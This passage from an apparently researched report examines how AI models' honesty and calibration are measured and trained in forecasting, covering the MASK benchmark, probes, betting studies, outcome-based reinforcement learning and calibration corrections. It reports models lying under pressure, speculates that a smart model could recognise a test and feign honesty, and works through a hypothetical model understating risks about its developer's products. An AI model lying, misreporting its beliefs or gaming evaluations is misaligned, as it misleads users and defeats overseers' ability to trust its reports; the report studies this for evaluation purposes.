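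A further experiment casts more doubt on written reasoning as an explanation. The researchers made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the test questions, its immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its confidence hardly changed, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So for most questions, the model had its answer and its confidence before it wrote any reasoning.

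### Asking first, then applying pressure

Probes require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty using only the model's answers. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is intended to be accepted as true. To detect lies, it asks the model about the same fact with and without a reason to say something false.

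For example, one test question is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt might cast the model as a press officer for someone who wants the rate to be lower. In separate sessions, the model gets the question in neutral form three times, along with two related questions that it should answer consistently. If its neutral answers agree, they count as its belief. If they don't, the model counts as having no belief and can't be lying about it. A second model works out which claim each answer makes, and a program compares the claims.

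The benchmark has 1,500 of these examples, 500 of which the team keeps private. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. As a check, Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. Larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, so they count as having a belief, and can be scored as lying, in more cases. The positive correlation with accuracy is still a good reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of honesty.

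The pattern doesn't seem to be permanent. A later post, *smarter models lie less*, argues that the relationship has since reversed, but it describes the correlation as not very strong and adds that a sufficiently smart model might recognise a test and pretend to be honest. Developers have also begun training models directly for honesty, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that this reduces lying on MASK.

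The results for 2026 models are mostly much better, but they come from different versions of the test. The Claude figures are from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, and the Grok figures are from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Model | Result | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% honest | Anthropic's run |
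| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% honest | Anthropic's run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% honest | Anthropic's run |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% dishonest | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% dishonest | "MASK-Rectified" |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% dishonest | "MASK-Rectified" |

xAI's rectified version no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good argument for this change. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to take a position it believes is false, and around half do in the disinformation category. A model that writes a false press release on request isn't deceiving the person who asked for it, although it may help that person deceive others. But because of the change, the fall from 27% to below 2% doesn't show how much more honest Grok became.

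The leaderboard's honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs count as honest. Scale Labs puts these at about 25% to 35% of responses. A model that evaded every question would score 100. The top score was 96.3 in October 2026, barely above the 96.1 on Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

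MASK also relies on the neutral answer being honest. If a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, it passes. The benchmark also detects only outright contradictions, whereas a forecaster can mislead people by changing a probability slightly. Evaluators could adapt the method to probabilities by asking for the chance that a start-up survives five years, then asking again in a message from a founder who hopes for good news. If the model gives 15% the first time and 40% the second, and the founder's message contained no new information about the company, evaluators would know, without waiting five years for the outcome, that at least one answer isn't an honest report.

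Developers currently measure honesty and calibration separately. xAI reports that between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, dishonesty on its modified MASK fell from 43% to 27%, and calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* fell from 58 points to 19. xAI suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement in honesty. Following an instruction to answer honestly wouldn't by itself make a model's confidence accurate, so there is no strong reason to expect honesty and calibration to keep improving together.

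### Bets with fictional money

People sometimes test each other's sincerity by offering a bet. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a small pilot study, Todasco (2025) tried this with language models. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted which answers were right, so the bets were about other models' performance, not world events.

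In the control condition, the three models only predicted "correct" or "incorrect". In the betting condition, they started with a million units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. They were told to end with as much money as possible. Each model did three runs per condition, with results after every 25 questions. Each condition had 5,400 predictions in total.

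Betting made little difference to accuracy, which was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose faster with betting, by 12 percentage points from the first round to the last, compared with 3 without it. Nearly half of that difference arose because the betting runs started lower, at 75% compared with 79% for the control runs.

The size of the bets tracked correctness more clearly.

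| Stake (LLMCoin) | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that stakes show a model's confidence, which a plain yes or no hides. This is probably true, but the table overstates how much they show. In the first round, a million coins had to cover 150 bets, so the average stake couldn't exceed about 6,700. By the last round, the models had 4.3 million coins on average, enough for an average stake of about 29,000. They had also learned from three rounds of results, and their accuracy had reached 87%. Large bets were therefore more accurate partly because the models placed them later. Comparing large and small bets within the same round would remove this effect.

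The predictions were also easy. Four of the six models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 38% and 22%. Always predicting that those four would be right and the other two wrong would have scored 86%, better than the betting models' average. A large stake may often have meant only that the bettor had recognised one of the strong models.

Even if a model plays perfectly, its stake doesn't translate directly into a probability. With a chance p of being right, staking s at even odds gains s(2p − 1) on average. When p is above 50%, this gain grows in proportion to s, so a model maximizing its expected balance after one round should put the maximum on the ten or so predictions with the highest p and almost nothing on the rest. A more cautious bettor, maximizing long-run growth, would stake a fraction 2p − 1 of its money on each bet, which is 40% when p is 70%. An observer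 therefore needs to know the model's strategy to recover p from its stake. Todasco suggests using proper scores in future versions, which would solve this problem.

A fictional stake can therefore show that a model has some information about which of its answers are more reliable. But a bet encourages people to be sincere because insincerity costs them money. LLMCoin is worth nothing, so a model may have nothing to lose, and it could misreport its stake as easily as a percentage. The pilot also didn't have the models state percentages, so it can't show that betting reveals more than asking.

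### What a good score shows about honesty

Probes, pressure tests and bets are recent and imperfect ways to test whether a model reports what it believes. Forecasting scores are plentiful, but a good score isn't enough to show that it does.

A model can get a good calibration score without reporting what it believes, because reporting only base rates is enough. Suppose it believes, correctly, that half of a bank's 1,000 loans have a 10% chance of default and the other half 50%, but it reports 30% for every loan. Its ECE is zero, but the bank can't use its reports to tell the safer loans from the riskier ones.

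The best reply is that evaluators should look at a proper score, because withholding then worsens the score. The honest reports would get a Brier score of 0.17 and the uniform 30% gets 0.21, where lower is better. The difference, 0.04, is the average squared distance between the belief and the report. If a model's beliefs are calibrated, every misreport worsens its expected score in this way, so a model with an excellent score can't be withholding much.

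I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but the limit it sets is loose.

The part of a Brier score that comes from a model withholding what it believes can't be larger than the score itself. The best models score about 0.13 on hard questions, so the typical gap between their beliefs and their reports could in theory be as large as 36 percentage points (the square root of 0.13). Most of that 0.13 probably comes from real uncertainty about the future, but the score doesn't show how much.

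Comparing the same model under different conditions can help show whether its stated probabilities match what it believes. For example, the models that contributed less of their own information once they could see an outside forecast were leaving some of it out. A probe that beats the stated probabilities after a fair correction would be similar evidence.

The reply also assumes that the model's belief is more accurate than its report. If a model honestly reports 90% for events that happen 70% of the time, its Brier score on them is 0.04 worse than if it had reported 70%. A developer who selects models by their scores will therefore favour one that reports 70%, whatever it believes. Eternis-Forecaster's 93% for answers that were right 70% of the time may have been an honest report of an overconfident belief. Proper scores select for accurate reports, which are honest only when the model's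 beliefs are also accurate.

Average scores are least useful for detecting rare misreports. Imagine a model answers 1,000 questions, all honestly except five about the safety of its developer's products. On those five, it believes a serious incident has an 80% chance but reports 20%. Each misreport adds 0.36 to the expected Brier score for its question, which raises the average over all 1,000 questions by only 0.0018. Chance alone would typically move that average by about 0.008 if most of the forecasts were around 80% or 20%, so the average would not reveal the five misreports, even though those answers matter most.

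Evaluators who suspected a problem could score those five separately. If the model's belief was accurate, about four of the five incidents would occur. If a calibrated forecaster gave each of five independent events a 20% chance, four or more would happen less than 1% of the time. Such a result would be good evidence that the reports were wrong, but only after the incidents had happened. It wouldn't show that the reports were dishonest, because a model that sincerely underestimated the risk would have the same record. To distinguish dishonesty from sincere error, evaluators would need evidence of what the model believed at the time, such as a different answer to the same question when the prompt didn't mention its developer.

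## Training models on real outcomes to improve calibration

To improve a model's calibration score, developers can train it on questions with known outcomes so that it learns to state better probabilities. They can also adjust its stated probabilities afterwards, without retraining the model.

### Turning outcomes into rewards

The training is a form of reinforcement learning with a proper score as the reward:

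1. The developer picks a question that resolved after the model's training cutoff and adds news from before the outcome.
2. The model reasons in writing and states a probability. It answers the same question several times, and because its output is partly random, the probabilities differ.
3. A program scores each attempt against the outcome, usually with the Brier score.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

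Developers who train a model on past events don't have to wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a slower system that writes about 2,000 questions a day about future events and rewards the model's stored attempts as each event resolves.

To see what this training rewards, suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and a model makes four attempts at a question about one such event. Each attempt's reward is the negative of its Brier score, and the table shows how that reward compares with the average of the four.

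| Stated probability | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average over many such events | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The 90% attempt scores highest when the event happens, but it loses so much when the event doesn't happen that 70% scores higher on average.

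The last column shows how this can go wrong. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, normally divides each question's figures by their standard deviation so that every question has a similar influence. This removes the extra weight on confident predictions that turn out wrong, and the training pushes the model towards 90%.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem. After standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 8% were. But the model trained this way sometimes switched to Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both.

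### Results on yes/no forecasts

Turtel and colleagues trained a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, paired with related news headlines. They then added 100,000 questions written by a language model. They used each question only once, because repeating questions led the model to memorize outcomes. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
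|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax (a related algorithm), seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

With this many questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. The trained models were therefore still somewhat miscalibrated, but less so than o1, a much larger model. The market price was still much more accurate.

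The method also works on larger models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions. Training was less stable with the log score as the reward, possibly because a single log score can be arbitrarily bad, so Mantic used the Brier score. On questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models tested. On this log-based scale, always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from about 65% to 69%.

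Some of that gain could come from leakage. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. During training, the model probably read news from after some of the test questions had resolved. The models it was compared with had training cutoffs before the tournament began, so they did not have this advantage. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on questions dated after all their training questions had resolved.

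Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe that lets anyone try the method with a few commands. It trains a model on 1,024 questions from Prophet Arena, with the market prices removed. It improved the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B from 0.200 to 0.171, and that of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.229. About a fifth of GLM-5.3's gain came from no longer giving badly formatted answers, which the recipe scores as complete misses. The results are also noisy. There were only 256 test questions, and GLM-5.3's score once moved by 0.035 between consecutive checks.

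Thinking Machines gives only overall scores in both cases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was in calibration.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward leads to overconfidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a simpler reward that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Guessing therefore scores better on average than declining to answer, as it does on benchmarks graded this way. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training makes it match the model's accuracy.

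Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 63% of the answers right and had an ECE of 0.37. These add up to 100%, so the model must have claimed almost complete certainty on nearly every question.

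They then subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

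The point for a right answer is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Yes/no forecasting doesn't have this problem, because the model can't choose the event. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score would bring the problem back, even if the model still got a point for a right answer. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average.

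| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward reduced the ECE on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. On the other six tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. Better prompting improved calibration less than the Brier penalty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34.

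### Training on questions written from the news

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar reward to forecasting. The researchers wanted open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model that reasons badly about a yes/no question still has a good chance of being right, in which case training reinforces the bad reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a name.

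Prediction platforms have few questions of this kind, so Chandak and colleagues had language models write them. They started with about 248,000 articles published by five news outlets between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions per article, about 745,000 in total. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer and kept at most one per article. More than 40% of the remaining questions contained the answer, despite instructions not to include it. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote these, and a simple text search removed any that still contained the answer. After further filtering, about 52,000 questions remained. They form the OpenForesight dataset, which the probe experiments also used.

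Leaks can ruin training as well as tests, because a model that can find the answer in the question learns to look for it there instead of forecasting. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, and it became worse at forecasting. It did better when trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions than on 30,000 from which they had only removed the leaks. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, also stresses that training on the uncurated questions lowers performance.

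The team kept later news out by using monthly archives instead of a search engine and showing the model only articles published at least a month before a question's resolution date. The 302 test questions came from five other news outlets between May and August 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models.

Chandak and colleagues found that Damani's reward gave the model too little reason to attempt hard questions. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is its chance of answering correctly, so raising that chance from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. They therefore gave another point for a right answer, which makes the expected reward p + p². The same improvement then adds 0.0575, nearly eight times as much. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% and accuracy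 rose. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score on the test questions than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters. Several larger models still answered more questions correctly.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of OpenForecaster on 1,614 yes/no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Its Brier score was 0.157 and its ECE was 0.084, compared with 0.185 and 0.164 for Qwen3-8B, the model it was based on. AUROC, the measure of discrimination used for the probes, rose only from 0.633 to 0.663, so most of the gain probably came from better calibration.

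Chandak and colleagues also report more consistent forecasts for events up to 2028, but the size of the improvement is unclear because their main text gives 44% on the arbitrage measure and their detailed results give 15%. The detailed results also show the model became less consistent on the negation check.

### Whether calibration carries over to other tasks

Chandak and colleagues found that training OpenForecaster on forecasts also improved its calibration on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a broad set of academic questions). They suggest using the better calibration to reduce hallucination, for example by replacing answers given with less than 10% confidence by "I do not know". Developers might also be able to improve a general assistant's calibration this way without training it separately on every subject.

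The results from *Beyond Binary Rewards* support the same conclusion. Training on HotpotQA reduced expected calibration error from 0.40 to 0.21 on six other tests, and training on mathematics reduced it from 0.45 to 0.25 on five other tests. But errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large, and far above the 0.03 on HotpotQA itself.

Calibration may not even carry over from one kind of forecasting question to another. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on yes/no questions, its score on open-ended ones barely changed. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve its yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. The model improved on both kinds only when the training data included both.

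Training on outcomes can also improve calibration on some platforms' questions and worsen it on another's. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-32B on outcomes halved its calibration error. Dai and colleagues found a similar improvement on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, where the model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.111 to 0.046. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, however, it rose from 0.097 to 0.159. Dai and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but another trained model, OpenForecaster, did improve in their Kalshi test, so the test wasn't simply unfavourable to trained models.

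### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Adjusting a model's stated probabilities takes less work than retraining it. A developer collects a record of the model's past forecasts, works out how often the events at each stated probability happened, and replaces each new forecast with the observed frequency for its stated probability.

Suppose a model gave a 90% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 750 of them happened. Its Brier score on those forecasts is (0.90 − 0.75)² + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.21. If the developer replaces 90% with 75%, the first term becomes zero and the score improves to 0.1875.

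Most records have too few forecasts at each level to do this one level at a time, so developers fit a curve instead. One option is Platt scaling, which Metaculus bots would have benefited from in 2025. With its constants set to A = 0 and B = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of the odds:

| Stated probability | Stated odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
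| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |

Another option, isotonic regression, fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. Like other corrections that use only the stated number, it does little to improve discrimination.

Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator can improve discrimination because it takes the question as input, along with another model's forecast. The calibrator is a language model with only a billion parameters, and it produces a probability distribution over the event's true chance. The average of that distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the calibrator's uncertainty.

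The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide its distribution should be. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both average 60%, so they get the same score whatever happens, but the first is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question.

This table compares OpenForecaster, which is Qwen3-8B trained on outcomes, with the original Qwen3-8B after corrections. Dai and colleagues fitted the corrections to earlier questions from Metaculus and Polymarket.

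| Method | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |

Simple curves improved the forecasts more than outcome training did on the platforms used to fit the curves, but they made calibration worse on Kalshi. One likely reason is that a curve partly reflects how often a platform's questions resolve Yes, which can be very different on other platforms.

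The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator held up better, but part of its success may also come from base rates. A version given only the question, without a forecast to correct, had a Brier score of 0.140 on Metaculus and Polymarket, better than the 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts. Combining the two gave about 0.125, so Claude's forecasts also helped.

The best recent models may gain little from a correction to their probabilities. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) found no statistically significant overall gain from applying Platt scaling to his forecasting system, which was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains were small in preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5.

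### A better score without a better chatbot

A correction can improve a benchmark score without changing the answers that chatbot users see. Suppose a developer enters a forecasting tournament with a program that gets a probability from its chat model, applies the square-root correction and submits the result. When the model gives 90%, the program submits 75%, but someone who asks the chatbot the same question still sees 90%.

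The developer could add the correction to the chatbot, but it works only on numbers, and chatbots often write "almost certainly" instead. The correction curve must also suit the question. The Kalshi results show that a curve can fail on a new set of forecasting questions, so there is little reason to trust it on a medical question.

Outcome training changes what the model itself writes, but users benefit only if the developer trains the model they use. A company could enter a specialised forecaster like OpenForecaster or Mantic's model in a tournament and still sell an assistant that had none of this training. Evaluators would have to question the released assistant as its users do to find out how well calibrated it is.

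### Costs and side effects

This training is inexpensive by the standards of AI development. Chandak and colleagues spent about $3,000 generating their questions and used about 1,000 H100 GPU-hours for the final training run, or about 20,000 including their experiments. Turtel and colleagues' main training runs each took about three days on eight H100s, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. Training larger models this way would cost more, but a company that can afford to build one can easily afford the extra training.

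A Brier penalty does not seem to reduce accuracy much; on HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The drop was larger when Damani and colleagues first trained a model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics. This version was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model. They suspect that training on the examples erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

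Training can also improve a model's average score while making very wrong forecasts more common. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to favor reasoning that had led to better forecasts. Its average Brier score improved, but the share of forecasts with a Brier score above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. A score above 0.5 means the model gave the actual outcome less than a 30% chance.

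A model may hedge when the reward for being right is too small, as happened with the "Unknown" answers. In yes/no forecasting, a proper scoring rule discourages hedging.

The largest uncertainty is whether the improvement would survive the rest of a commercial model's training. Developers usually also train their assistants on what people prefer, and people may prefer a confident answer. Even a small preference can distort the numbers. Suppose training combines the Brier penalty with a bonus for approval that rises with the stated confidence, at a rate of a:

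expected reward = −(q − p)² + a × q + constant.

The best report is then q = p + a/2. With a = 0.2, a model that assigns an answer a 70% chance of being right does best by reporting 80%.

Chandak et al., Damani et al. and Turtel et al. all tested their models immediately after outcome training, so their results don't show how further training would affect calibration. The evidence from other models is mixed. GPT-4's internal probabilities became less calibrated during post-training, and Damani et al. cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. But they also cite 2023 research which found that, for assistants trained on human preferences, written confidence was better calibrated than internal probabilities.

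Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the Brier penalty in the final stage of training and giving it more weight. If they multiply the penalty by w, the distortion in the formula shrinks to a/(2w), so quadrupling the penalty would cut the exaggeration from ten points to 2.5.

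## Public scores as an incentive for developers: the proposal and the record so far

Training a model to state better probabilities costs a large company very little, so whether a company does it depends mostly on its incentives. Some researchers hope public test scores can provide an incentive.

### The proposal

An earlier proposal, *Truthful AI* (2021) by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, relied on rules instead of rankings. It argued for standards against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the AI system could have recognized this. Institutions would evaluate systems before release and rule on disputed statements afterwards. The standards concern truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the facts but can't easily find out what a system believes.

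A standard like this works better for plain statements than for probabilities, because outsiders can judge probabilities only over a long record. A public score summarises that record.

Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), by *Truthful AI* co-author Lukas Finnveden, lists ways to make AI better at helping people reach correct beliefs, such as improving AI forecasting. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI. Finnveden writes that publicly evaluating today's models on abilities like forecasting "could slightly improve incentives for labs to get better at them". He makes this point in one sentence and doesn't give evidence or explain how the incentive would work.

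He gave a fuller argument that August in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He argues that most attempts to improve AI's judgement don't matter for long, because larger models overtake them or companies do the same work with more money. A good benchmark can matter for longer, since developers may spend years trying to beat it. It can also persuade AI companies and governments to invest by showing them what is possible.

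Finnveden was unsure how well a specialised test would persuade people, since they may ignore it and judge models by other benchmarks or by their general impression of how smart the models are. He thought AI forecasting might also fail to catch on, since forecasting with probabilities largely has not caught on among people, but he considered it more likely to succeed because developers already measure AI with numbers. Overall, he was "somewhat" in favour of using tests and demonstrations to motivate others.

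Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) turned the idea into a plan for a public test suite, which it calls epistemic virtue evals. The suite would apply proper scoring rules to models' stated probabilities across many subjects. It would also measure qualities such as clarity and resistance to flattering the user, and present the results in leaderboards that journalists could easily use.

Forethought expects the suite to give developers something to train towards and to warn users and the press if a product does more for a company's engagement figures than for its users. It also expects some people to choose products by their scores, but concedes that "most people probably aren't going to look this stuff up whatever you do". It therefore aims to reach journalists and other influential readers.

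The plan has attracted some interest. The LessWrong post *Good AI epistemics as an offramp* calls such tests a promising direction. A prototype leaderboard, *epistemic-bench*, includes calibration among its seven measures, but it labels its scores as demos, so they aren't results. Its overall score is the plain average of the seven, so a model could score 21 points lower on calibration and lose only three points overall.

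### Whether anyone notices

Four things have to happen before a published score helps an ordinary user. Buyers, journalists or the company's own staff have to notice it. The company has to make the score a target and change its training to meet it. The change has to reach the product people use, and it has to improve the probabilities the product gives them. If each step had an independent 70% chance of happening, all four would happen only 24% of the time. "Slightly" is a sensible word for this effect, although an inexpensive test can be worthwhile even if its chance of success is low.

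The scores themselves already exist, but calibration is rarely the headline. Neither *Humanity's Last Exam* nor ForecastBench ranks models by it.

Developers pay attention to public benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, advertises its results on outside tests, at least when it does well on them. Its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It also cited a spreadsheet test from Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the AA-Omniscience index.

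These tests measure whether a model can complete a task, and a developer can win on them without making the model's stated confidence better calibrated. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none on calibration or forecasting. Factual accuracy sometimes gets its own section, as in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, a launch post from late September.

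One test in the November launch comes closer to penalising errors. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. The zero score discourages adding doubtful claims that the task doesn't need. But the work must also meet every requirement to pass. When a model lacks a required fact, leaving it out guarantees failure but a guess might succeed, so the scoring still favours guessing, as ordinary grading does.

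Developers also pay some attention to forecasting contests. xAI and Google DeepMind had entries near the top of ForecastBench in July 2026, so at least two developers of major chatbots have teams that care about the ranking. The organisers also test many models themselves, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, so a model can appear there without its developer's involvement. Forecasting companies have the most to gain from publicity, because they sell forecasts. Mantic, for example, publicised its trained model's results on Metaculus questions in a guest post for Thinking Machines.

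The evidence is weakest for buyers, since there seems to be no study of whether businesses or individuals choose an assistant by how well calibrated it is. In his January 2024 essay, Finnveden proposed asking government staff, AI researchers and voters what would make them trust an AI system, including particular test scores, but he warned that people often can't predict how they would react to a hypothetical situation. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could offer business customers a choice between two assistants, show calibration scores to half of the customers, and see whether the scores change what they buy.

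### What developers measure

Companies rarely disclose their internal targets, so the best public evidence is what they choose to report in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing and safety. OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 in 2023, but they covered only the model's internal probabilities, which users never see.

In 2025 it published a chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, showing how often ChatGPT made false claims in real conversations.

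| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main (its successor) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking (its successor) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

This is a large improvement, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* presents fewer hallucinations as one of the model's main advances. The result shows that a developer can make factual errors a priority and reduce them. However, the chart counts a false claim made with complete certainty the same as one that began with "possibly", so the company could improve every figure in it without making the model any better at expressing doubt. Part of the gain for gpt-5-main may also come from making fewer claims, since its responses also contained fewer correct ones.

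OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports the share of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% right and 49% wrong, and the October version got 44% right and 52% wrong. If the rest were refusals to answer, both versions answered about 95% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report a score that penalises errors, but readers can calculate one by subtracting the wrong percentage from the right, which gives −3 for August and −8 for October. Measuring calibration would require the confidence attached to each answer, which the addendum doesn't provide.

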